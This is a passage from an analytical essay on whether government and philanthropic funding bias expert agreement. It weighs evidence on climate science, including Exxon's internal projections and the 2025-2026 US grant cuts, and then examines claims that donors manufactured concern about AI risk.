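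Wojick and Michaels are less convincing on how to detect bias. They say that the strongest evidence may be specific allegations of bias. But people make such allegations when a subject angers them, and by this standard vaccine research would look deeply biased. They also propose comparing how much the government spends on rival hypotheses. In 2010 the US Global Change Research Program, which coordinates the climate research of thirteen federal agencies, spent much of its money on subjects such as the carbon cycle and the effects of warming. Wojick and Michaels contrast this with research on how the sun affects the climate and see an apparent bias. Yet funders should spend less on a hypothesis that has done badly in tests. Few agencies now pay for research into whether excess acid is the main cause of stomach ulcers, for example. It would be better to check whether reviewers turned down good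 proposals about the sun, but Wojick and Michaels point out that agencies rarely release rejected proposals.

Judith Curry, a climate scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology who often criticized the mainstream of the field, welcomed the paper. In *Is federal funding biasing climate research?*, she picked out nine of the fifteen practices as potentially the most important, including all four in the first two rows of the table. She also drew attention to a double standard in disclosure. Four co-authors of a commentary supporting carbon standards proposed by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had received about $46 million in grants from that agency, according to a letter by the climate skeptic Christopher Monckton, and the authors had declared no competing financial interests. Soon failed to disclose a much smaller sum, $1.2 million. Most disclosure rules cover commercial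 money but not government grants. Journals could easily inform readers better by asking authors to list both.

### Pay, uncertainty and rivalry

Defenders of climate scientists often reply that nobody enters the field to get rich. Skeptical Science's *Climate scientists would make more money in other careers* reports that in Penn State's geosciences department around 2011, the average tenured professor earned about $120,000 and a new hire a little under $70,000. Oil companies would have paid many of them more. Grants don't usually add much to a salary either. 4gravitons' *Government Science Funding Isn't a Precision Tool*, a physics blog post from 2025, explains that when a grant covers part of a scientist's pay, the university contributes less. The scientist gains time away from teaching and perhaps a slightly better chance of a raise.

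This is a good answer to the charge that climate scientists are greedy, but few careful critics make that charge. Curry complains that large state universities judge researchers by how much grant money they bring in, so that grant money determines their laboratory space, prestige and promotion as well as their salaries. A reader of Skeptical Science reported hearing a similar argument from investors, who said that only believers in human-caused warming could get funding, "whether it makes you 'rich' or not." Funding could favor believers in this way even if salaries are low.

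A better reply is that scientists who wanted money would say something else. Kirk-Davidoff (2006), a climate scientist who had once written a paper with Lindzen, pointed out that most of the public accepted by then that there was a problem, so researchers who wanted bigger budgets should have emphasized how much they still did not know. Instead they said that the basic question was settled and that money should go to cleaner energy.

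The reply only partly succeeds. Kirk-Davidoff conceded that climate researchers might have had reason to exaggerate 25 years earlier, when few people worried about warming. Settling one question also doesn't end a field's funding. Once doctors knew that a virus caused AIDS, governments paid for research on how to treat it. Lindzen complained of a similar shift in climate science in 2003, when the National Research Council, which advises the US government, favored research on the effects of warming over research on how sensitive the climate is to carbon dioxide. Researchers probably attract the most funding by saying that a danger is grave but its details are uncertain. A desire for money might therefore explain exaggerated warnings about future damage better than it explains agreement that humans are causing the warming.

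Scientists also compete with each other. Grist, an environmental news site, published a reply from a scientist who imagined two researchers raising their funding by 20% each if they colluded to mislead the public. Either could do much better by showing that the other's work was worthless and taking all the money. A commenter on Kirk-Davidoff's post added that research funding is a commons, so individuals have little reason to make sacrifices to enlarge it. If a researcher's exaggeration brought an extra $1 million to a field of 1,000 people, that researcher could expect about $1,000 of it but would take the whole risk of being caught.

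These objections are strong against a conspiracy, but they work against a selection effect only if a challenger can enter the competition. If grant reviewers favor applicants who agree with them, each applicant gains personally by agreeing, and the commons argument no longer applies. The manufacturers of heart-rhythm drugs created a selection effect without a conspiracy when they stopped paying the researchers who found problems.

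The drug companies could do this because they knew which result they wanted and could watch each project closely. Government agencies have much less control, as 4gravitons argues. They fund thousands of projects on the advice of committees whose members often know little about the details, and they lack the staff to check whether a researcher has changed direction or formed an unwelcome opinion. This makes a conclusion effect less likely. But 4gravitons concedes in the same post that grants have an enormous influence on research topics and also affect which young scientists can stay in the field and whom universities hire. Of the common replies, this one addresses selection most directly, but it does not rule selection out.

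Some dissenters have had successful academic careers. Lindzen held a named professorship at MIT and Curry chaired a department. John Christy and Roy Spencer, two prominent critics of mainstream climate science, built their satellite temperature record at the University of Alabama in Huntsville with federal support. Their record shows the lower atmosphere warming by about 0.15°C per decade, somewhat more slowly than some other records. Lindzen would answer that only the most senior scientists can afford to dissent, and a few prominent cases can't show what happened to doubters early in their careers. Better evidence comes from people who reached their view before the grants, or whose funders had reason to want a different answer.

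### Physics older than the grants

The idea that carbon dioxide warms the planet is much older than the research budgets that Lindzen and Nova describe. In 1859 John Tyndall measured how carbon dioxide and water vapor absorb heat. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated by hand that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 5 or 6°C. Guy Callendar, a British steam engineer who studied the climate in his spare time, argued in 1938 that carbon dioxide was already warming the planet.

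Later estimates were lower than Arrhenius's. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald, who worked at a US government laboratory, used a computer model to estimate 2.3°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide. A National Academy of Sciences panel put the range at 1.5 to 4.5°C in 1979. In 2021, after four more decades and many billions of dollars of research, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. The range had narrowed around the same central value of about 3°C, whereas one would expect the estimates to have risen with the budgets if funding had rewarded alarming results.

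The expectation of warming was also fairly common among researchers before climate research funding rose sharply. In *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus*, Peterson, Connolley and Fleck (2008) looked for papers from 1965 to 1979 that discussed where the climate was heading. They found 44 that pointed to warming, 7 that pointed to cooling and 20 that were neutral. Governments funded some of this work, but few politicians then had climate policies to defend.

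Agreement that humans had already caused most of the observed warming came later. In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC said that the warming so far might be largely natural. It concluded in 2001 that most of the recent warming was likely due to greenhouse gases, and in 2007 it raised its confidence to 90%. The prediction of warming therefore passes the first test, whether the belief came before the money, but the agreement on its cause does not, because it formed while research budgets were growing. The evidence was also growing in those years, so the timing alone cannot show whether funding or evidence explains the agreement.

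### A doubter's temperature record

Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, thought problems in earlier studies cast doubt on whether the planet was warming at all. He founded Berkeley Earth to re-examine the temperature record. Its initial funding included $150,000 from a foundation started by Charles Koch, which had also supported opponents of mainstream climate science, according to Scientific American's *Converted Contrarian Argues Humans "Almost Entirely" to Blame for Climate Change*. The team analyzed 14.4 million monthly temperature observations from 44,455 sites, five times as much data as NASA and two other government groups had used in their separate analyses.

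*The Conversion of a Climate-Change Skeptic* (Muller, 2012) describes how the Berkeley Earth team tested the skeptics' main objections. Some skeptics thought that growing cities had warmed the thermometers near them, so the team repeated the analysis with rural stations alone. Others suspected government scientists of choosing convenient stations, since earlier groups had used fewer than 20% of those available. Berkeley Earth used nearly all of them. It also analyzed good and poor stations separately and automated its adjustments to the data. None of these tests changed the results much. The team found that the land had warmed by about 1.4°C in 250 years and that earlier estimates of the rate of warming were correct.

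Muller then concluded that humans were almost entirely responsible. The rise in temperature matched the rise in carbon dioxide better than anything else the team tried, and showed no sign of following solar activity. This match is weaker evidence than the temperature record itself, because two curves can rise together without one causing the other. Muller acknowledged that it did not prove causation but said any rival explanation would now have to fit the data at least as well. Curry, who had co-authored the project's first four papers, declined to work on this one and called its analysis "way oversimplistic."

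In the same article, Muller wrote that much of what people attribute to climate change is speculative, exaggerated or wrong, and he rejected any link between warming and Hurricane Katrina. Someone who had changed sides to please a new audience would probably have accepted more of its claims.

It is less clear whether Muller's funders wanted a different answer. Berkeley Earth's donors, listed in *Financial Support*, include the Koch foundation and a natural gas association's foundation, but also the US Department of Energy and a climate research fund created by Bill Gates. Gas producers can gain from climate policy if it hurts coal first. In an interview excerpt posted by the Charles Koch Foundation (2017), Muller said that the foundation had asked only for transparent, high-quality work and was not upset by the findings. Most of the donors attached no conditions to their money. Muller's own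 earlier doubts are therefore better evidence of independence than the Koch grant. The result also counts against part of Nova's argument, since a team set out to find errors in the record, had the money to do so, and confirmed the record instead.

### Exxon's private projections

Exxon had a much clearer interest in the opposite conclusion, because evidence that burning oil was warming the planet threatened its business. Its scientists still began warning executives about global warming in the late 1970s.

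Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, tested the company's projections against the temperatures that followed. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers and found 16 temperature projections from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists had produced 12 of these with models they built or ran themselves, and had taken the other four from outside research.

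They counted a projection as accurate if its trend matched the real one within the margin of error. Ten of the 16 were accurate, or 63%. Many of the projections were versions of the same forecast for high, medium and low emissions, and grouping these raises the share to 10 of 12, or 83%. Of the six individual projections that missed, four predicted too little warming and two predicted too much. On average the company's scientists expected warming of 0.20°C per decade, plus or minus 0.04°C, which matched the average from academic and government researchers. They also predicted that human-caused warming would first become detectable around 2000, give or take five years, and the IPCC's verdict came in 2001.

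Supran and colleagues also scored the projections on a scale where 100% means a perfect match with observations and 0% means no better than a forecast of no change. The company's own models averaged 72% on temperature over time. The projections that James Hansen of NASA presented to Congress in 1988, which critics often call alarmist, scored between 38% and 66%.

ExxonMobil's leaders told the public something different. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand climate change well enough to make reasonable predictions. The company's interests affected what it told the public much more than what its scientists told their managers.

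The study by Supran and colleagues received money from the Rockefeller Family Fund, according to the paper's record, and two of its three authors had given expert input to lawsuits over climate change. A reader who applies the funding charge evenly should take both facts into account. But the Exxon documents are public, so anyone can compare a 1982 graph with later temperatures.

The projections depended partly on academic research. Exxon's scientists worked with university researchers on 11 of the 12 projections that came from their own models, and everyone relied on the same basic physics. Even so, evidence of this kind can restore much of the weight that expert agreement loses when its funding is suspect. In the earlier example of ten experts and a 5% suspicion of their funder, the likelihood ratio was only about 1.5. Adding two sources with an interest in the opposite conclusion, each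 right 90% of the time and independent of everyone else, would raise it to about 120. The methods Exxon shared with academics make the real gain smaller, but suspicion about government grants does not reduce it, because Exxon's managers did not need a government to approve their planning documents.

### What governments would gain

Researchers in countries with very different interests have reached the same conclusion. In 2005 the national science academies of eleven countries, including the United States, China, India and Russia, jointly stated that humans had probably caused most of the recent warming. Government delegates approve the summaries of IPCC reports line by line, including delegates from Saudi Arabia, which depends on oil and has often pressed for weaker wording. Scientists in these countries read the same journals, so their agreement is not fully independent. But American agencies'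 desire to protect their budgets does not explain why the Russian and Chinese academies would agree with them.

The theory also holds only if the US government gains from the finding. An agency like the EPA plausibly does, because the finding gives it more to regulate. The elected politicians who control the money have mixed interests at best, since measures against climate change raise prices and threaten jobs in some of their districts. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy, but the same Congress kept funding climate research. The stories Kirk-Davidoff had heard of political pressure on grants were about officials telling researchers not to publish findings of high climate sensitivity until after an election. In 2025 a US administration that rejected the mainstream view made its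 preference unusually clear.

Agencies also have different interests. Wojick and Michaels note that the National Science Foundation exists to fund research in general, so it is less likely to want support for a particular policy, though it might still protect an established theory. NASA can justify launching satellites whether or not the planet is warming. The fourth test is whether the funder gains from the conclusion, so by that test the charge is most plausible for research that a regulator pays for and uses to defend its own rules. It is much weaker for the measurements and physics behind the claim that humans are warming the planet.

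### What outsiders can check

Some climate scientists have made their work harder to check than it should be. The University of East Anglia in Britain, which maintained one of the main temperature records, resisted requests for its data, and Wojick and Michaels reasonably include this among their examples. Berkeley Earth later built its own record, published its data and computer programs, and found the same warming, so the university's secrecy had not hidden a false result.

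The claim can also be checked against climate scientists' predictions. In 2015 Lindzen wrote that all predictions of warming since the last warming episode began in 1978 had greatly exceeded the warming that occurred. He had some basis for this, because the IPCC had reported in 2013 that 111 of 114 model runs showed more warming between 1998 and 2012 than had occurred. The following years were much hotter. Carvalho, Rafael and colleagues (2022), in *How well have CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6 future climate projections portrayed...*, compared three generations of models with observations and found that they had projected slightly less warming than occurred. If researchers had been exaggerating to win grants, their models should have projected too much warming.

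Outsiders can also look for publication bias, in which dramatic or positive results get published more easily than dull ones. Michaels (2008), in *Evidence for "Publication Bias" Concerning Global Warming in Science and Nature*, sorted recent papers in those two journals by whether they made the outlook better or worse. Papers with bad news greatly outnumbered those with good news, and Michaels calculated that such an imbalance was almost impossible by chance. The calculation assumes that good and bad surprises are equally likely, which is true only if earlier forecasts were neither too mild nor too severe. *Science* and *Nature* also favor striking findings in every field.

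Harlos, Edgell and Hollander (2017) examined 1,154 experimental results from 120 papers and reached the opposite conclusion in *No evidence of publication bias in climate change science*. If researchers had been hiding weak results, small studies with no significant effect should have been missing from the literature, but they were not. They did find exaggeration in the papers' abstracts, which reported larger effects than the main text, especially in prestigious journals. Published effects also grew larger within two years of the IPCC's 2007 report, which is roughly what one would expect from Lindzen's loop, though other explanations are possible.

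Research on the consequences of warming has produced clearer signs of bias. Clements, Sundin and colleagues (2022) reviewed 91 studies of how more acidic oceans affect the behavior of fish. Early studies, often small ones in prominent journals, reported large effects, but the average effect in later studies was close to zero. In *Selective reporting and the social cost of carbon* (2015), Havranek, Irsova and colleagues analyzed 809 estimates of the economic damage from each extra ton of carbon emissions. Estimates that could not rule out zero damage appeared less often than they should have, and the bias was stronger in peer-reviewed journals than in unpublished papers. After correcting for this bias, Havranek and colleagues put the average between $0 and about $130 per ton.

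These findings justify some caution about dramatic claims of damage, particularly those that rest on a few early studies. The findings do not show that government money caused the bias, because none of the analyses compared government-funded studies with others. Journals that prefer exciting results could have produced the same pattern, as they have in fields unrelated to climate policy.

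## When the US government wanted a different answer

If climate scientists agree because the government pays them to, they should start to disagree when it prefers to fund doubt. Donald Trump's second administration showed that preference soon after taking office in January 2025. It cancelled research grants, chose five critics of mainstream climate science to write an official report, and set out to repeal the legal basis for federal climate rules. By late 2026 some researchers had changed the words they used and perhaps the topics they studied, but climate scientists had shown no sign of changing their view of what is warming the planet.

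### Flagged words

Federal agencies began screening research grants within weeks, under executive orders aimed mainly at diversity programs. Staff at the National Science Foundation (NSF) searched active grants for words on a list much like one that Republican Senate staff had published in October 2024. *The New York Times* then compiled the words that several agencies were flagging, including "women," "equity," "pollution" and "climate crisis." The press called these banned words, but researchers who used them did not automatically lose a grant. By January 2026 the NSF had reportedly cancelled or suspended 1,996 grants (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, *Science under Threat?*, 2026).

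Rohner and colleagues used the list to measure how researchers respond to a funder's wishes. They studied economists, who post working papers long before journals review them, so a change in what they write shows up within months. The first version of the study, from February 2026, covers 14,412 papers that two research networks released between 2020 and 2025. It compares US universities that got an above-median share of their research money from the NSF with those that relied on it less. Anything that affected all American economists equally, such as a change in academic fashion, cancels out.

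A simple word search would have misled them, because economists also write about "equity" in companies and "bias" in statistics. They used an AI model to classify, from each abstract, whether a flagged word concerned gender, race or the environment. After the list appeared, the share of papers with such a word fell by 7.5 percentage points at the universities that relied more on the NSF, relative to the others. This was a large fall, because only about 15% of those universities' papers contained such a word over the whole period.

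Few of these economists had an NSF grant to lose. When Rohner and colleagues left out papers that acknowledged NSF money, the fall was almost identical. The government has no direct control over working papers either. The economists, or their universities, seem to have been trying to protect future funding. When the researchers compared each economist's papers with the same person's earlier work, the fall was smaller, at 4.6 points, and could more easily have been due to chance.

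The effect shrank further in a revised version, which Rohner and colleagues released in November 2026. They added papers from a third source, extended the period to June 2026 and ranked universities by their reliance on all federal research money. With 28,081 papers, the fall was 2.5 points. About 11% of the papers contained a flagged word in one of the three contexts. If the list had had no effect, a fall at least that large would appear by chance about 5% of the time. The share of abstracts containing any flagged word, regardless of context, did not fall, so the result depends on how the AI model sorted the words. Its sorting matched the subject codes that economists give their own papers fairly well. The effect is probably real, but the February figure was probably too high.

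Even a modest effect supports part of the critics' case. The government made its preferences known, and people it was not paying adjusted what they wrote. Defenders of the researchers usually reply that a government can't monitor thousands of people closely enough to influence them, but this influence didn't require close monitoring. Economists who avoid a word when one government dislikes it may also have used it more often when an earlier government liked it. Rohner and colleagues cannot tell whether that happened, because their method detects changes after 2024 but not how much researchers were already adjusting before then. Still, a critic can now reasonably suspect that funders' preferences explain some of the earlier growth in papers that mention the climate.

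The change may be mostly in wording. The flagged list includes "pollution" and "clean energy" but not "climate change," and before 2025 only a quarter of papers about the environment used any of the listed words in their environmental sense. Rohner and colleagues therefore had the AI model judge what each paper was about without showing it the list. Relative to other American economists, those at universities that relied more on federal money used the flagged environmental words less, by about one percentage point, but wrote about the environment roughly as often as before. These estimates are imprecise because only 44 papers from the more dependent universities used a flagged environmental word after the list appeared.

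Topics may have shifted more in other comparisons. About half of the overall fall came from papers whose main question concerned gender, race or the environment, though that half, taken alone, could be due to chance. Papers about the environment became about three percentage points less common in the United States relative to Britain, whether or not their authors' universities relied heavily on federal money. American economists in general may have begun to avoid the subject, or British economists may have taken it up.

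The study did not measure what the economists concluded. An economist who writes "dirty air" instead of "pollution" can still report the same number of deaths from it.

### Grants that move scientists to new subjects

Grants can change what scientists study without intimidation. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) compared scientists who had won clean-energy grants from the Department of Energy or the NSF with similar scientists who had not. After the grants, the winners' publications shifted further toward the subject of the grant than the others' did. The shift was largest for grants from ARPA-E, a branch of the Department of Energy that seeks out researchers from outside clean energy. It was smaller for the NSF's general calls for proposals.

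This is good evidence for the first two of the Cato Institute's fifteen biases, which concern agencies that steer research through their programs and calls for proposals. An agency that wants more studies of the harm from warming can probably get them by asking for them specifically. It would be odd if targeted funding had no effect, since such programs are meant to attract people to a problem. But some winners may have planned to change subject before they applied, which would make the grants look more influential than they were.

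However, a chemist who moves from plastics to batteries has not changed an opinion. The study shows that funding affects which topics researchers work on, but the funding charge requires that it change their conclusions or select for people who favor one answer. Selection is more plausible here, because ARPA-E's success shows that money can bring new people into a field, though it doesn't show that money favors people with a particular opinion.

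### Five scientists and their reviewers

The administration also wanted a different conclusion, because it hoped to repeal the endangerment finding, the EPA's 2009 ruling that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. Most federal limits on those gases depend on that ruling. In April 2025 the administration dismissed nearly 400 volunteers who were writing the next National Climate Assessment, a federal report on how warming affects the country. On July 29 the Department of Energy (2025) published a draft report by five scientists whom Energy Secretary Chris Wright had assembled, and described it as "a critical assessment of the conventional narrative on climate change."

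The five were John Christy, Judith Curry, Roy Spencer, the physicist Steven Koonin and the economist Ross McKitrick. According to the Department of Energy, they concluded that warming from carbon dioxide appears to do less economic damage than people commonly believe and that aggressive efforts to prevent it could do more harm than good. They also expected US policies to have a direct effect on the global climate too small to detect.

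All five had criticized mainstream climate science long before Wright chose them. RealClimate's *The Endangerment of the Endangerment Finding?* (2025) described the group as the "usual suspects," plus Curry and McKitrick. The government therefore got a different answer by asking different people, and there is no sign that it changed any scientist's mind. Getting that answer took a few months, which should worry anyone who relies on official reports, whichever party is in power. A critic could fairly suspect earlier administrations of choosing their advisers in the same way.

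Even this report accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet. It suggested that other scientists may have underestimated the sun's contribution to warming in the late 20th century, but its main conclusions were about harm and policy. Wright's foreword called climate change "real," and the U.S. Climate Alliance (2025), a coalition of state governors, quoted the line approvingly in a letter attacking the rest of the report. The administration could have chosen almost anyone, and it chose scientists who agree with the mainstream on the basic physics. This is some evidence that few credible scientists reject that physics, although the administration may also have avoided more extreme skeptics because they would have been easier to dismiss.

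On September 2, 2025, more than 85 scientists published an over 400-page review of the report. Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University and Robert Kopp of Rutgers University organized the review. The reviewers accused the five authors of citing research selectively, picking convenient data and using faulty statistics. Menton (2026), a blogger who supports repealing the endangerment finding, answers such attacks in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* by calling the authors "five of the top people in the field."

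Comparing 85 names with five proves little, because the reviewers volunteered and may not represent climate scientists as a whole, and Wright chose a small group on purpose. The reviewers' incentives are more informative. Many of them worked at American universities and were publicly contradicting a department that funds climate research, while the government was cancelling grants. If federal money had determined what they said, they would have praised the report or kept quiet. They may have cared more about their standing among other climate scientists, which would have given them a reason to criticize it.

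Wright disbanded the group in September, while a lawsuit accused the department of setting it up illegally. A federal court later found that the group had violated transparency laws, according to a legal motion that Menton quotes.

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, published their own assessment two weeks after the scientists' review. They concluded that the 2009 finding had been accurate and that even stronger evidence now supported it. The Academies paid for this work from their own endowment, but federal contracts provide much of their income, so they had a financial reason to avoid angering the administration. This made them an opposed-interest source on this question. The assessment shows that the Academies did not adopt the administration's position, but critics can still object that they drew on the research of a field that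 earlier governments had funded for decades. The assessment cannot rule out that this earlier funding influenced the conclusion.

### A repeal based on law

The EPA's 2025 proposal relied mainly on the five scientists' report to argue that there was "insufficient reliable information" to support the 2009 ruling, according to *The Legal Case Against the EPA’s Rescission of the Endangerment Finding*. But when the EPA completed the repeal on February 12, 2026, it relied mainly on the legal argument that the Clean Air Act gives it no role in controlling greenhouse gases, as Chemnick (2026) explains in *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump’s next climate rollback*. The agency also argued that limiting vehicle emissions would be futile. The states and environmental groups that sued say it first based this claim on the five scientists' report, then replaced the report with a new analysis that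 it had not shown to the public.

The EPA's lawyers probably thought the report would be hard to defend in court after the reviews and the transparency ruling. But they had another reason to prefer the legal argument, so the choice was not necessarily an admission that the scientific case had failed. If the courts accept that the Clean Air Act does not cover greenhouse gases, a future administration could not bring the rules back by pointing to better science.

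The repeal took effect in April 2026 and ended federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. By mid-August the court hearing the challenges had not begun taking written arguments on the main questions. On September 14 the EPA (2026) repealed most of the Biden administration's greenhouse gas rules for power plants and proposed to rescind the rest. Gross (2026) reports in *Trump Doubles Down on Climate Denial* that the agency now argues these plants' greenhouse gases do not contribute to dangerous air pollution.

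The government was not entirely consistent. While the EPA was denying that it had any authority over greenhouse gases, the Justice Department was helping oil companies fight a lawsuit by the city of Boulder, Colorado. The department argued in its Supreme Court brief that states should not replace the EPA as the country's main regulator of those gases. One environmental lawyer told Chemnick that the EPA was trying "to have their cake and eat it, too." But no part of the administration was rewarding scientists for saying that humans are dangerously warming the planet, so a researcher who wanted to please it would have known to play down the danger.

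### How much the test can show so far

The EPA reversed its official position within about a year of the administration taking office, and economists appear to have changed their vocabulary about as quickly. The reviewers and the National Academies, however, defended the mainstream view of why the planet is warming. We would expect this if evidence sustains scientists' agreement, but critics can give four reasons to expect the same result if money sustained it.

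The most serious objection is that the period is short and today's climate scientists built their careers under earlier funding. A professor who has published for 30 years on human-caused warming would lose face by recanting, and with tenure has no need to. If past funding kept doubters out of the field, two years of different funding would not bring them in. Researchers can also expect the government's wishes to change again, and may be waiting for that. In *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (2026), Menton suspects the court of waiting too, by delaying the case until a Democratic administration might take over in 2029.

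In the earlier example of ten experts, the likelihood ratio rose from 1.5 to 6.4 if they kept their view after the funder switched sides, assuming that bought experts would do so only one time in ten. The gain is much smaller if they are slower to move:

| Chance that bought experts keep their view after the funder switches sides | Likelihood ratio if all ten keep it |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 6.4 |
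| 50% | about 2.1 |
| 90% | about 1.6 |

If funding works by selecting who becomes a climate scientist, 90% is probably closer to the truth over two years than 10%, so the test is so far only very weak evidence against that version of the charge. It already counts against the version in which scientists shade their results to win their next grant, because they should have started softening those results by now. A critic who says two years is too short has to drop the claim that climate scientists readily follow the money and argue instead that money selected them long ago.

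Critics can also point out that European and Asian governments, American states and private foundations still pay for climate research, so a scientist who loses a federal grant may hope for one of theirs. This makes the test less conclusive, but it also weakens the original charge, which blamed the US government's near-monopoly on funding. A critic who now argues that other funders sustain the agreement has to explain why they would all want the same conclusion.

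Finally, economists' behavior may be a poor guide to that of climate scientists, who could yield to government pressure more or less readily. Only 6.5% of the American papers in the November version of the flagged-words study acknowledge NSF money, and 17.7% acknowledge any federal agency. Climate scientists depend on the government much more, so they have a stronger reason to please it. But they can hardly avoid mentioning the climate, whereas an economist who studies pollution can fairly easily switch to studying taxes.

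Researchers could settle much of this by applying Rohner and colleagues' method to climate science and recording conclusions instead of words. They could track published estimates of how much of the warming humans have caused, and how much more a doubling of carbon dioxide would bring, comparing American laboratories that rely heavily on federal money with laboratories in Europe. If the American estimates began to fall relative to the European ones without new evidence to explain it, the critics would have found that funding affects conclusions.

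## The claim that philanthropists bought concern about AI

Critics of concern about AI risk mostly blame private donors for experts' agreement, whereas critics of climate science blame governments. The donors they mainly have in mind are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple's fortune supplies most of the money that Coefficient Giving distributes. The charge began in 2023 as a complaint about who was advising Congress, and by September 2026 senior members of the US government were making it.

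### From policy fellows to the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In October 2023 Politico reported, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, that Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows working on AI in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy had also given $97 million to a technology think tank at Georgetown University and, that spring, more than $15 million to the RAND Corporation for research on AI and biological risks. The critics Politico interviewed mostly feared that talk of extinction would distract lawmakers from harms AI was already causing, such as bias and misinformation.

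Most of this is evidence of a publicity effect. A fellow in a senator's office can change what the senator hears about AI without changing what computer scientists think. Open Philanthropy's $5.2 million grant to the Center for AI Safety can likewise spread a view without changing what scientists think. The grant helped pay the people who collected signatures for a public statement the center organized in May 2023, which warned of extinction from AI. The most eminent signatories, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had built their careers on neural networks without Open Philanthropy's help.

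Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the media cover technology, extended the complaint to the whole field, calculating in December 2023 that effective altruists had put about half a billion dollars into groups concerned with AI existential risk. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, drew on this research in November 2025. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks blamed a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' distrust of AI. As evidence, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI would do more good than harm.

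The poll doesn't support this explanation well. In the same international survey, Canadians (40%) and the Dutch (36%) were about as wary as Americans, although donors had spent far less in those countries. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people mostly worried about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the donors' main concerns. That reply is weaker now than it was in 2025, because 63% of Americans in a September 2026 Politico poll said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*).

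That month several leaders of the AI industry called for slower development, and the administration responded by attacking the effective altruism movement. Trump called the fear of AI a hoax. Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism," and that one of its under secretaries described the ideology behind AI safety as "pretty dystopian." A White House memo accused the movement of preferring "shrimp over families," a reference to its work on animal welfare. These attacks publicized the funding charge but added no evidence about whether the money had changed anyone's opinion.

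### What the totals count

Estimates of the money involved range from half a billion dollars to $43 billion. Some of the difference is due to real growth in funding. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and field building. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Weiss-Blatt's total had risen to about $2.9 billion by October 2026, and Coefficient Giving's new grants could account for more than half of the increase.

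Much of the remaining difference comes from adding together different kinds of money, such as grants that researchers have spent, gifts that organizations have received, pledges to give, and forecasts of future wealth. Totals can also be too high when money passes between groups and is counted twice. If a donor gives $10 million to one group, which passes it to another, counting both transfers gives a total of $20 million.

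Weiss-Blatt's first total left out $665 million given to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for controls on AI. In a post saved on the bookmark page *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt added this sum to two tallies, raising one from $500 million to about $1.1 billion and the other from $883 million to about $1.5 billion. The institute had received nearly all of the money in 2021 as a single cryptocurrency gift from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, and had granted only a small part of it to researchers. The larger totals therefore measure the funds available to the movement better than they measure its spending.

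The largest figure comes from *The $43 Billion Machine*, by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group. It counts $5.9 billion that donors have given and $37.8 billion that they have pledged. About two-thirds of the money given, $3.9 billion, is grants from Coefficient Giving, apparently for all of its causes. But AI safety received only about a third of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed in 2025. Coefficient Giving has also committed $1 billion to GiveWell, which funds programs such as malaria prevention (GiveWell, *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026). The Bull Moose figures also include donors such as Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, who is better known for supporting Democrats than for concern about AI.

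Much of the $37.8 billion seems to be shares that the co-founders of Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, have promised to give away. Most of that money has not yet reached anyone, so it cannot explain what experts already think. The group's president described the whole $5.9 billion as support for "Democrats and left-wing causes" (Buzzetti, in *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*), although that total includes money for mosquito nets.

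The Bull Moose Project has its own interests. According to the blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, it shares an address and has financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, to which Trump gave $1 million. These ties don't make its figures wrong, just as funding from Coefficient Giving doesn't make a safety researcher wrong. But the $43 billion figure is flawed because of what it includes.

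The movement's own account of its funding also needs correcting. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, says that global health has received much more money than AI for many years (eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026)). That was true in the past, but AI may now receive about half of Coefficient Giving's money. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that the funder was on track to give about $2 billion to all causes in 2026, and the estimate of half assumes that more than $1 billion of its commitments are for AI safety.

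### The funders' replies

Open Philanthropy told Politico that it had no active role in choosing, training or placing the Horizon fellows. Its spokesperson, Mike Levine, said it also funded AI policy work by people who did not particularly share its concerns about catastrophe. He called it "misguided" to think that the donors or the people they funded wanted to make money. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the program did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. RAND and the Georgetown think tank said their funders had no control over their findings.

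The reply about money is plausible for Moskovitz, who was already worth billions and promised to put any profit from AI investments back into philanthropy. It is less convincing for the staff of organizations that might close if the donors lost interest. Even if all these replies are true, they do not rule out a selection effect.

### Choosing people who already worry

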